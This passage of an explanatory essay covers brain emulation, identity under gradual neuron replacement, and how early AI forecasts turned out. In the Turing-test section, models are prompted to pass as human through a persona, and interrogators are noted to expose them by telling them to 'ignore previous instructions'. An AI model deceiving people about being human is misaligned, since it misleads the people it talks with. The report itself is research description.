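A finished map would still leave out much of what Minsky thought engineers would need to know. Electron microscopes show where neurons connect but reveal little about the molecules there, which largely determine how strong a signal is and what effect it has. The map is a bit like a circuit diagram that shows all the wires but none of the component values. Expansion microscopy may help provide some of this missing information. Researchers make the tissue swell, in one case about sixteenfold in each direction, until an ordinary light microscope can show individual synapses. They can also label particular proteins, but they have not yet mapped a whole mammalian brain in this much detail.

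### Recording and simulating activity

Researchers also need to record what the neurons do. In animals, they often genetically engineer neurons to glow when active. They have recorded about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain this way, but only about once a second, which is too slow to catch individual signals. In mice, they have recorded up to a million neurons at once, about 1.4 percent of the brain.

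Brain tissue scatters light, so these methods can pick out single cells only in the top millimeter or so of a mouse's brain. Moravec's later operation avoids this problem, because removing one layer exposes the next. But Zanichelli and colleagues consider such optical methods unworkable in people for now, partly because they require genetic engineering. Instead, researchers insert thin probes during brain surgery. They have recorded about 100 human neurons at once from a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

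The next step is to turn the maps and recordings into a working model. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either contain the memory or report that it was missing.

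Models of small animals can already do quite a lot. Researchers have used the fruit fly's wiring map to predict which neurons respond when the fly feeds or grooms itself. Another team built a virtual zebrafish with two cameras for eyes, then ran the same model in a robot, which held its position in flowing water using only vision. But the fish model is based on the average activity of groups of neurons, not on a wiring map. No model yet reproduces a fly's whole brain at rest, with every neuron active at its normal level. None of the models Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed scored well on all ten of their criteria.

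For larger brains, modelers have to guess much of the wiring. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland modeled 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex and placed connections where the simulated neurons came close together. The model's activity resembled that of living tissue, but this doesn't show that the wiring was right, because many combinations of settings can produce similar activity. Moravec's surgeon would face the same difficulty when adjusting a program until its signals matched the patient's, since two programs could both match everything the tissue did during the operation and still behave differently the next day.

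Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron. At that rate, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips they considered. Human neurons may well need more, and the chips would have to exchange data very quickly, but large AI data centers already contain far more chips than that. The published summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) identifies experimental data as the bottleneck, not hardware or algorithms.

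### Electrodes and new tissue

A replacement part for the brain must send signals back to it as well as read them. Neuralink is testing an implant in people with paralysis that has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the first three participants had used it for more than 4,900 hours in total and could control a computer cursor with it. In one participant, some threads retracted after surgery. The device has about one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain. Minsky imagined at least a thousand times as many electrodes in the corpus callosum alone.

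Sending signals to chosen neurons is harder still. Researchers can do it in animals by making particular neurons sensitive to light, but they cannot yet do this safely in the human brain. The electrical stimulation doctors use for conditions such as Parkinson's disease affects large groups of cells at once.

The closest approach to Moravec's button is probably an experiment that Robert Hampson, Theodore Berger and colleagues reported in 2018. They studied the hippocampus, a region people need to form memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. From recordings, they built a mathematical model of how one part of each patient's hippocampus responds to another. When they stimulated the responding part with patterns from the model, the patients did about 35 percent better on memory tests. The researchers had used each patient's own signals to work out what part of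 the brain should do next, but the model was based on a small number of neurons and helped living tissue instead of replacing it.

Researchers have made more progress on Minsky's other suggestion, replacing worn-out tissue with grown cells. In September 2026, Stanford researchers reported transplanting small clusters of brain tissue, grown from human cells, into mice they had engineered to lack almost all of their cerebral cortex. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), the tissue filled the empty space and formed working connections with the mouse's brain and spinal cord. In earlier experiments, rats' own cortex had competed with the human tissue for room and connections.

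The result shows that new tissue can join an existing nervous system, but not that it can take over the work of a missing cortex. Move the Needle's *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (2026) adds that mice without most of their cortex could still walk and explore, and that only closer tests revealed problems with coordination and memory. Normal walking in a mouse with a transplant is therefore weak evidence that the transplant is helping. The mice had also lacked a cortex since early development, so other parts of their nervous systems had time to compensate, which an adult patient's might not have. Cottier, in *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds*, points out that the more immediate use is research into conditions such as autism and dementia.

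The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US agency that funds ambitious medical research, has taken up the idea of replacing brain tissue in people. In 2024 it hired Jean Hébert, a biologist who had proposed replacing an aging neocortex bit by bit with young tissue. ARPA-H's program on the functional repair of neocortical tissue aims to restore abilities lost to strokes and other brain damage.

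Hébert argues that the brain can move functions from old tissue to new if surgeons replace the tissue slowly enough. People with slow-growing tumors in language areas sometimes keep their speech because other areas take over, while a stroke in the same place can suddenly destroy it. This supports Minsky's guess that the rest of the brain could retrain new tissue. But a person who can still speak may have lost memories that the damaged tissue held. Even replacing the whole neocortex would leave most of the brain's neurons in place, since about 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head.

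### Building atom by atom

Minsky took his manufacturing method from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who proposed machines that could build almost anything by assembling it one molecule at a time. In 1989 IBM scientists used the tip of a microscope to move 35 xenon atoms into the shape of the company's initials, and other researchers have since made a working transistor from a single phosphorus atom in silicon. But this is slow laboratory work on flat surfaces. Nobody has built the general-purpose assembly machine that Minsky described, let alone one that can copy itself.

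The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that nobody would ever build a machine that could make things atom by atom. He said that to control a chemical reaction, the machine would have to hold many atoms at once, and its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that ribosomes already build complicated molecules precisely without such fingers. Ribosomes show that molecular machines are possible, but they work in water and can join only a small set of ready-made pieces, so they are poor evidence that a machine could build a computer by putting any atom anywhere.

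Engineers have reached Minsky's trillion parts using a version of the bulk manufacturing that he expected atomic machines to replace. Chipmakers form huge numbers of transistors at once by printing patterns on silicon, and in 2024 Cerebras introduced a chip the size of a dinner plate with four trillion transistors. A synapse does more than a transistor, so the chip is not close to being a brain. But making the parts now seems to be less of a problem than knowing what to build.

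### The gap to a human brain

| Measure | Best result so far | Whole human brain | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a complete wiring map | About 166,000 (fruit fly) | 86 billion | About 520,000 times |
| Human tissue imaged in enough detail to show synapses | About 1 cubic millimeter | About 1.4 million cubic millimeters | About 1.4 million times |
| Human neurons recorded individually with one probe | About 100 | 86 billion | About 860 million times |
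| Electrodes in a Neuralink implant | 1,024 | 86 billion, at one per neuron | About 84 million times |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record from neurons at one time has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. If that exponential growth continued, closing an 860-million-fold gap would take about 75 years. This projection is rough, because most of the progress was in animals and light scattering may slow progress in larger brains.

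Researchers may not need to record every neuron, however. Zanichelli and colleagues propose first studying small animals, where researchers can map the wiring and record most of the activity, to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does. Modelers could then work out the activity of a larger brain mainly from a map. The summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could make a large difference.

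This plan would not lead to Moravec's operation. Its maps come from dead, sliced brains, so the first human emulation would probably be a copy of someone who had already died. To replace a living brain piece by piece, a surgeon would also need to read and control individual neurons, which is the requirement current technology is furthest from meeting.

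## Would the person survive having their brain replaced?

Suppose that a surgeon could carry out Moravec's operation perfectly, so that a computer did everything the patient's brain used to do. The patient wakes up, recognizes old friends and says that all went well. The computer might still have no experiences and only behave as if it did. Even if it is conscious, it might be a new person with the patient's memories rather than the patient.

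### What Minsky and Moravec assumed

Both men assumed that a part of the brain matters only for what it does, so an artificial part made of any material could replace neurons if it responded to every signal as they did.

Minsky expected critics to object that a machine would still lack sentience, consciousness, spirit or soul. He replied that every philosophical proof of this assumes what it is supposed to prove, "the existence of some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He argued that human thought has many ingredients and existing machines lacked dozens or hundreds of them, so it made no sense to look for a single missing one. If a machine could get stuck on a problem and switch to another approach, as people do, he argued, "you'd certainly think it was conscious."

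He was right that an undetectable ingredient would explain nothing about behavior. But people easily detect their own experiences, such as the pain of a toothache. Observers' opinions of a machine don't settle whether it has experiences. For example, people confided in Weizenbaum's ELIZA even though it understood nothing.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) set out a matching view of the person, "pattern identity", which says that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. He preferred it to "body identity", which says that a person lasts only as long as the stuff of a particular body continues. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." In *Mind Children* he pointed out that bodies replace their atoms over a lifetime. This shows that a person can outlast any particular atoms, but a living body can too, so it is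 no reason to prefer pattern identity to body identity.

An essay in The New Atlantis compares uploading to a voodoo priest trapping a soul in a doll. Moravec partly conceded the point, since he thought his view had "clear dualistic implications" because a mind that can move between machines is in some sense independent of them. That doesn't make the mind supernatural, since a computer file can also move between disks.

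### Searle's silicon brain

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, and that minds are a product of the brain's particular causal powers. In his best-known example, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. The person gives good answers without understanding any of the Chinese.

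Searle thought consciousness might not require flesh. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he allowed that, for all anyone knows, someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips. But the chips would need whatever powers enable a brain to produce thought, and running the right program would not guarantee that they had them.

In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle imagined surgeons gradually replacing a patient's brain with silicon. In one possible outcome, the patient's experience shrinks while their behavior stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Eventually the patient has no experience left, and nobody else can tell from their behavior.

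### Chalmers's reply

The philosopher David Chalmers used the same kind of operation to argue the opposite. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that any two systems with the same detailed organization have the same experiences. By organization he means the parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and inputs. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. His main argument goes like this:

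1. Suppose that the principle is false, and that a silicon system organized exactly like a conscious person has no experiences. Chalmers calls it Robot.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. Behavior would never change.
3. Experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between vivid experience and none. No known law of nature has a break like that.
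5. If it faded, there would be someone halfway, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Watching a basketball game, Joe sees pale pink but says and believes that he sees bright red.
6. Joe's reasoning works perfectly, and it is implausible that a rational, conscious person could be so wrong about their own experience.
7. Experience therefore probably doesn't fade, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers has a good answer to the objection that Searle's patient seems to escape the sixth step by knowing that something is wrong. The remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done in an ordinary brain, so nothing in them corresponds to the new thought "I'm going blind". Searle could hardly say that the silicon is thinking it. The patient's horror would have to be independent of everything happening in the brain, which is an odd result for a philosopher who holds that brains produce minds.

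Searle's side would do better to accept that Joe is wrong about his experience and argue that this is not so implausible. All the evidence that rational people know their own experiences comes from people with ordinary neurons, and Joe is not one of them. Some real people who have gone blind also insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's mechanisms work as well as anyone's. But the philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's ability to observe his own experience is failing badly, and that calling him healthy because his organization is normal assumes the point at issue. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports this objection and finds it understandable, though he suspects someone could repair the argument.

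Mogensen himself rejects the choice between sudden and gradual disappearance. Suppose admirers replace a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, if an experience is a pattern of brain activity, it may become unclear whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but he never has a dim one. In that case, nobody who is definitely conscious is mistaken about their experience.

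This is ingenious, but it requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many others doubt. It also requires each experience to depend on a pattern across much of the brain. If sight depended only on the visual areas, surgeons could replace just those, and the patient might still hear the crowd but see nothing, and not notice the loss.

Chalmers claims only that denying his principle has implausible consequences, not that he has proved it. He has made a fairly strong case for replacing neurons with exact equivalents, but Moravec wanted to go further. He expected engineers to rewrite the brain's program so that it reached the same results in fewer steps. His example was the story of the young Gauss, who added the numbers from 1 to 100 by noticing that they form 50 pairs that each total 101. Gauss got the same answer, 5,050, that he would have got from 99 additions, but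 by a different process. A brain program with many such shortcuts might no longer have the organization that Chalmers's argument is about.

Moravec also suggested a portable computer that would watch its owner for years, learn to imitate them well enough to fool friends on the phone, and take over when the owner died. It would copy the owner's behavior but not the process in the owner's head, so the owner would not survive even by Moravec's own definition of a person.

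### Penrose's review of *Mind Children*

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, objected to Moravec's operation in The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He thought a volunteer would hardly notice the loss of a small part of the brain. But as the surgeon removed more, less of the conscious self would remain to notice anything, so awareness could disappear, whatever the computer went on to do. He also complained that Moravec never told readers that his view of the mind was controversial and, in particular, that he ignored Searle.

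Penrose distinguished three views. They have different consequences for the screen on which, in *Mind Children*, surgeon and patient compare the program's signals with those of the living tissue:

| View | Can a computer reproduce what the brain does? | Would the result be conscious? | What the screen should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's: thinking is computation | Yes | Yes | A match |
| Searle's: computation alone doesn't produce a mind | Yes, in principle | No | A match |
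| Penrose's: conscious thought involves physical processes that no computer can calculate | No | No | A mismatch, sooner or later |

Penrose's view is therefore easier to test than Searle's. If Penrose is right, Chalmers's argument does not apply to Moravec's patient, because Chalmers considers only replacements that do exactly what the neurons did. Chalmers sees little evidence that neurons do anything a computer could not calculate. Penrose feared that if Searle was right and Moravec's supporters got their way, unconscious robots would rule the planet.

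### Which copy is the patient?

Moravec himself raised the hardest problem for pattern identity. He imagined a transmitter that scans a traveler, takes the body apart atom by atom, and sends a description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. If two receivers pick up the signal, two people step out, each remembering the start of the trip. Moravec said both are the traveler.

This cannot be literally true. Suppose Anna enters the transmitter and copies of her wake up in Boston and Chicago. If the Boston copy is Anna and the Chicago copy is Anna, then the Boston copy is the Chicago copy, just as x = y and x = z together imply y = z. But one can be eating breakfast while the other is asleep. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that this is also a problem when there is only one copy. The machine does the same thing in Boston whether or not a receiver in Chicago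 is switched on, so it is hard to see why a second copy would stop the first from being Anna.

Moravec compared a person to the message "I am not jelly", which remains a single message however many books contain it. In that sense, Anna's copies could be one person, as two volumes can be the same novel. But Olson points out that many objects can share a pattern, as they can share a color or a number, and the pattern itself cannot wake up or think. Only a particular thing that has the pattern can do that, and Anna's copies are two such things.

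Moravec accepted that copies become different over time. He thought that destroying one on arrival would kill nobody, but that doing so after a year would be murder. This may be a sensible way to judge how much would be lost in a death, but it depends on how similar the copies are, not on whether they are the same person. By his own account, the copies are two people after a year, so they cannot both be Anna. He even called a recent backup tape "a slightly different person" from its owner.

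### Parfit's answer

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about identity. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man who often travels by a machine that destroys his body on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. One day a new scanner leaves him alive on Earth but damages his heart, and he learns that he has a few days to live. He talks by video to his replica, who promises to care for his wife and children and finish his book. The man finds this only a little consoling.

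Parfit agreed that the replica is someone else, but denied that the traveler's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death. He thought a person's survival consists entirely of more particular facts, such as the continued existence of a brain and overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits. He compared people to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting and some of its members later start one with the same name and rules. If the rules don't cover this, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even though everybody knows exactly what happened.

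If so, people should ask whether the things they care about will continue. Parfit gave the analogy of an artificial eye that sends the brain the same signals as a natural one. In his view, what its owner has is just as good as seeing, even if someone insists that it is not really seeing. Similarly, he considered being destroyed and replicated about as good as ordinary survival.

The copying problem supports Parfit's view. Anna's memories and plans continue in Boston whether or not there is a copy in Chicago. She cannot be identical with both copies, but whatever made one copy worth having is still there when there are two. This defends Moravec's proposal better than his own argument does, because it does not require two people to be one. But patients who wanted to live forever would instead get something Parfit considered about as good. Parfit's replica also has a brain of flesh and blood,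 so a patient whose replacement was a computer would still need Chalmers to be right about consciousness.

### The living body

Olson thinks that people are material things, most likely living organisms, or perhaps brains. Nobody can send a dog by telegraph, and he thinks the same is true of people. A scan may leave an organism unharmed or destroy it, but it doesn't turn the organism into information. If he is right, the patient in Moravec's own story doesn't survive, because the patient was the abandoned body, which dies at the end of the operation.

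An example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, which Parfit discusses, supports the view that a person's identity depends on their brain. A surgeon tells you that you will suffer terrible pain while he replaces your memories and character with Napoleon's. Most people would still dread the pain because they expect to feel it themselves, even though hardly any of their pattern will be left.

Moravec dismissed such instincts as an "evolutionary hangover" and compared them to a fear of flying. But we know flying is safe because we can count surviving passengers. The same check would not work for patients, since every copy would say it had survived.

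Olson and Parfit may both be right. The patient might die, as Olson believes, and leave behind someone whose existence is nearly as good as the patient's own survival. The two philosophers would then disagree mainly about how much that death matters.

### Does it help to go slowly?

Many people would trust a gradual operation more than an instant scan. Moravec thought a person would survive either, and called the belief that a scan makes "only a copy" an understandable misconception.

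If people are material things, there is some reason to replace the brain gradually rather than all at once. Parfit describes a wooden ship that is still the same ship after fifty years of repairs in harbor have replaced all its original wood. Olson agrees that a material thing can change all its parts, provided it doesn't change them all at once. He also finds it harder to construct a case with two equally good candidates for being the original when the replacement is gradual.

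But Moravec's operation is quite different from repairing a ship, because shipwrights fit new planks into the old hull, while his surgeon moves the brain's work to a separate computer and leaves an empty skull. Replacing neurons with chips inside the head would be a closer match. Even then, the surgeon would do all the work, whereas a body largely renews itself. Olson believes a material thing must help cause its own continued existence.

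Replacing the brain gradually would not solve the copying problem either. Once the program was in a computer, anyone with access could copy it. The surgeon could also keep the removed clumps of neurons alive and put them back together, so that a living brain and a computer both claimed to be the patient.

It is also hard to say how slow the replacement would have to be for the person to survive. If a surgeon could replace the neurons one by one over a year, a faster one might do it in a day or a thousandth of a second, and no particular speed seems to separate survival from death. If Chalmers is right, speed shouldn't matter for consciousness, because his principle applies to the finished system however it was made.

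### What could the button show?

If the patient pressed Moravec's button and noticed a change, that would be good evidence that the program was faulty. But if the patient noticed nothing, this would not show that experience had stayed the same, even if the program was exact and replaced a large part of the brain. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals it would have received without the program, so the patient would say "no difference" whether or not the experience had changed. Comparing the experience with a memory of a moment ago wouldn't help, because the patient would judge that comparison the same way too.

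Chalmers describes a similar switch, which connects either a neural circuit or its silicon equivalent. If silicon produced blue experiences where neurons produced red ones, an apple would flicker between red and blue as he flipped the switch, and he would not notice. He finds this even harder to believe than fading experience. He says the experiment would be pointless because he already knows he would report a steady red. He thinks this report would be hard to dispute, though not a proof. But Searle could predict the same report, so it doesn't favor either theory.

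In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) does not find it absurd that a person's experience could change without their noticing. If the front of the brain gets exactly the same signals from the back, introspection might well miss a real difference in experience. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers the fading qualia argument stronger than the dancing qualia argument.

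Pressing the button provides even less evidence about identity. In one of Parfit's examples, the traveler on Earth thinks, "Snow is falling." His replica wakes up on Mars, seems to remember thinking this a moment ago, and continues, "So it must be cold." The replica believes he had both thoughts, but he had only the second. If Moravec's operation killed the patient and created somebody new, the new person would also remember pressing the button and feeling no difference.

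## Which of the forecasts came true, and when?

None of the pioneers' dated forecasts about what machines would be able to do came true on time. Several came true decades late, and the broadest still have not. Moravec's later forecasts of computer hardware were fairly accurate. The table shows where the forecasts stood in December 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
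| Simon and Newell: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Came true in 1997 | 30 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Came true in 1996 or 2026, depending on the test | 29 or 59 |
| Simon and Newell: critics admire a computer's music | 1967 | Probably came true by 1997 | About 30 |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories are about programs | 1967 | True of only part of the field | 59 so far |
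| McCarthy's reported goal: a fully intelligent machine | 1973 | No | 53 so far |
| Attributed to Minsky: a machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | No | 48 so far |
| Good: a machine that can design better ones | 1978 | Not without human help | 48 so far |
| Good: a really useful artificial brain | About 1979 | Arguably came true in the early 2020s | More than 40 |
| Simon: machines capable of any human work | 1980 | No | 46 so far |
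| Minsky: AI "substantially solved" | 1992–1997 | No | 29 so far |
| Turing: a computer fools three interrogators in ten | About 2000 | Came true in 2014 or 2025, depending on the test | 14 or 25 |
| Turing: people speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | 2000 | Nearly true | 26 so far |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 2000, later 1984–2004 | No | 22 so far |
| Moravec: human-level machines | 2010, later about 2020, the 2030s and 2040 | First two dates missed | 16 so far |
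| Minsky: machines "may" surpass people | "Within our lifetime" | Not by his death in 2016 | 10 so far |
| Turing: a machine stands a chance with "no questions barred" | 2052 or later | Not yet due | |
| McCarthy: "five to 500 years" | 1982–2477 | Still open | |

### Chess

The chess prediction, the easiest to grade, came true after forty years instead of the ten that Simon and Newell had predicted. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, losing the first game, winning the second, drawing the next three and winning the last. The official title was not at stake, but Simon and Newell had made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing.

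Gobet's obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* reports that Simon was pleased and considered 30 years instead of 10 a rather small error. The wait was 40 years, so either Simon or Gobet seems to have confused it with the 30-year delay beyond the forecast. Simon was disappointed, however, that Deep Blue had won mainly by brute force.

He had hoped for something more like MATER, a program he developed with George Baylor and his son Peter. It looked for checkmates by concentrating on checks and on moves that left the opponent few replies. If each position offers three checks and each check allows two replies, a four-move combination has 6^4, or 1,296, possible lines, compared with about 656 billion when both sides consider 30 moves every time. But a program that searches this way can find only one kind of combination, which most chess positions don't contain.

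Simon died in 2001, before a program that searched more selectively overtook the brute-force programs. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Simon had long argued that recognizing patterns makes selective search possible, and AlphaZero worked roughly that way. But it learned its patterns in millions of games, whereas Simon and his colleagues wrote their rules of thumb by hand.

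### An important new theorem

In the extracts that Conversable Economist prints, Simon was careful to say that his theorem program discovered proofs and did not just verify them, since a simple procedure could verify a proof. To pass his test, a computer must therefore find the proof itself, and the theorem must be important.

| Result | What people did | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Four-color theorem (1976) | Reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases | Checked the cases |
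| Robbins conjecture (1996) | Stated the problem, found a simpler condition to aim for, and chose the search settings | Found the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Stated the problem and guided the approach for months | Found much of the argument and helped put it into checkable form |

The four-color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. The theorem is important, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised the proof and used the computer for more than a thousand hours of checking.

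The Robbins conjecture is a better case for Simon. It says that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins posed it in the 1930s, and good mathematicians had failed to settle it. William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, found a proof after about eight days of searching. EQP manipulated symbols by rules and favored short formulas, which made it fairly similar to the Logic Theorist. The case is weaker on importance, because few mathematicians outside logic and algebra needed the result.

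In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Harrison Dupré (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the announcement set off a controversy about credit. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI.

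Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. If true, it implies that the error in a standard formula for counting the primes below a number grows hardly any faster than the square root of that number. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,628.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints much of the announcement. Alpöge wrote that he had been working toward combining two ideas from a simplified setting, and had guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain as long as the square root of the length of the sum they were studying, so a sum of length one million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected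 that line alone to astonish other mathematicians.

He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

1. The hypothesis appears correctly in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted the wording.
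2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that his files prove exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.
4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also includes a 265-page draft guide for human readers, but the guide relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. Mathematicians therefore know the proof is right but don't yet understand all of it.

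People contributed less to many of the other results that year. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

On a generous reading, the prediction came true with the Robbins proof, 29 years late. If the theorem has to matter to mathematics as a whole, 2026 is a safer date, which makes the delay 59 years. Recent forecasters made the opposite mistake and predicted dates that were too late. According to Mowshowitz, forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus were still around 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz adds that many users had not updated their estimates, so informed forecasters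 probably expected somewhat earlier dates.

### Music and psychology

The music prediction has no agreed test, since critics also disagree about music that people write. The best early evidence comes from the composer David Cope, whose program broke a composer's works into fragments and recombined them into new pieces in the same style. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, one by Cope's program, and one in Bach's style by Steve Larson, a music professor there. The audience thought the program's piece was the real Bach and Larson's was the computer's. But the program borrowed a great deal from Bach, and Cope chose which of its pieces people heard.

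Recent listening studies have had mixed results. In 2023 Zongyu Yin and colleagues at the University of York reported that listeners with musical knowledge still rated human compositions clearly above those of every program tested, including neural networks. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported that 97 percent of the 9,000 people it surveyed in eight countries could not tell which were which after hearing two AI tracks and one human one. That is weaker evidence than it seems if people had to label all three tracks correctly, because someone who tossed a coin for each would fail seven times in eight. A song can also pass for human without being any good. Cope's program had already impressed musicians, so "about 30 years late" is a fair grade, but a critic who also wants originality could reasonably reject it.

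The psychology prediction failed at first for practical reasons. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked through the 1960s reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller favored the new approach. The center's computer ran for about 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, and 56 of those hours were spent on debugging and maintenance. The center was still not simulating thought in 1969. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the mind as a kind of computer only after they had personal computers in their laboratories, from the late 1970s. Simon found this explanation convincing.

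Since then, many researchers who study memory, attention or problem solving have written their theories as programs. Theories of personality, relationships or psychotherapy are mostly in words, so the prediction about "most theories in psychology" has still not come true. The prediction also counted qualitative statements about programs, so a theory that describes memory as storage and retrieval might qualify without anyone having written a program. Even by that looser standard, much of the field would not qualify.

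Gobet writes that Simon was sometimes disappointed in his last years because his kind of psychology was being overtaken by connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks, and then by neuroscience. Connectionist models are also computer programs, so their success supports the prediction, but not Simon's view that the programs would work by manipulating symbols.

### Turing's imitation game

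Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran an experiment very close to the five-minute game in which Turing expected a computer to fool three interrogators in ten by about 2000. For up to five minutes, each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a research recruitment website. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games.

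They told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also told some to play a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation therapist from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators chose each program as the human.

| Program | All games | Students | Prolific participants |
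|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 far exceeded the 30 percent that Turing predicted, and interrogators picked it as the human more often than the real people. Without the persona, it fell just short of 30 percent among the students. Short, casual answers give an interrogator little evidence, so the persona may have hidden weaknesses as well as adding charm. Jones and Bergen reply that hiding weaknesses is not enough, because the program has to seem more human than the person it is compared with.

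ELIZA's 27 percent success rate with the Prolific group suggests that Turing's 30 percent threshold is easy to reach. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. A program may have reached the threshold in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had fooled 10 of 30 judges. With so few judges, though, its true success rate could easily have been under 30 percent. The forecast came true 14 years late if that test counts, or 25 years late otherwise.

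Turing was much further off about memory. He thought the program would need about 125 megabytes, but the 405 billion adjustable numbers in Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly 6,500 times as much.

The experiment is a weaker test of his later, more cautious forecast that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance with "no questions barred". Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. Experts who used such tricks for an hour might catch today's models regularly. Jones and Bergen recommend longer tests and expert interrogators.

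Turing's forecast that people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted has only partly come true. Companies now sell models with a "thinking" mode, and few customers object to the word, but many philosophers still object when it is used seriously.

### Any work a person can do

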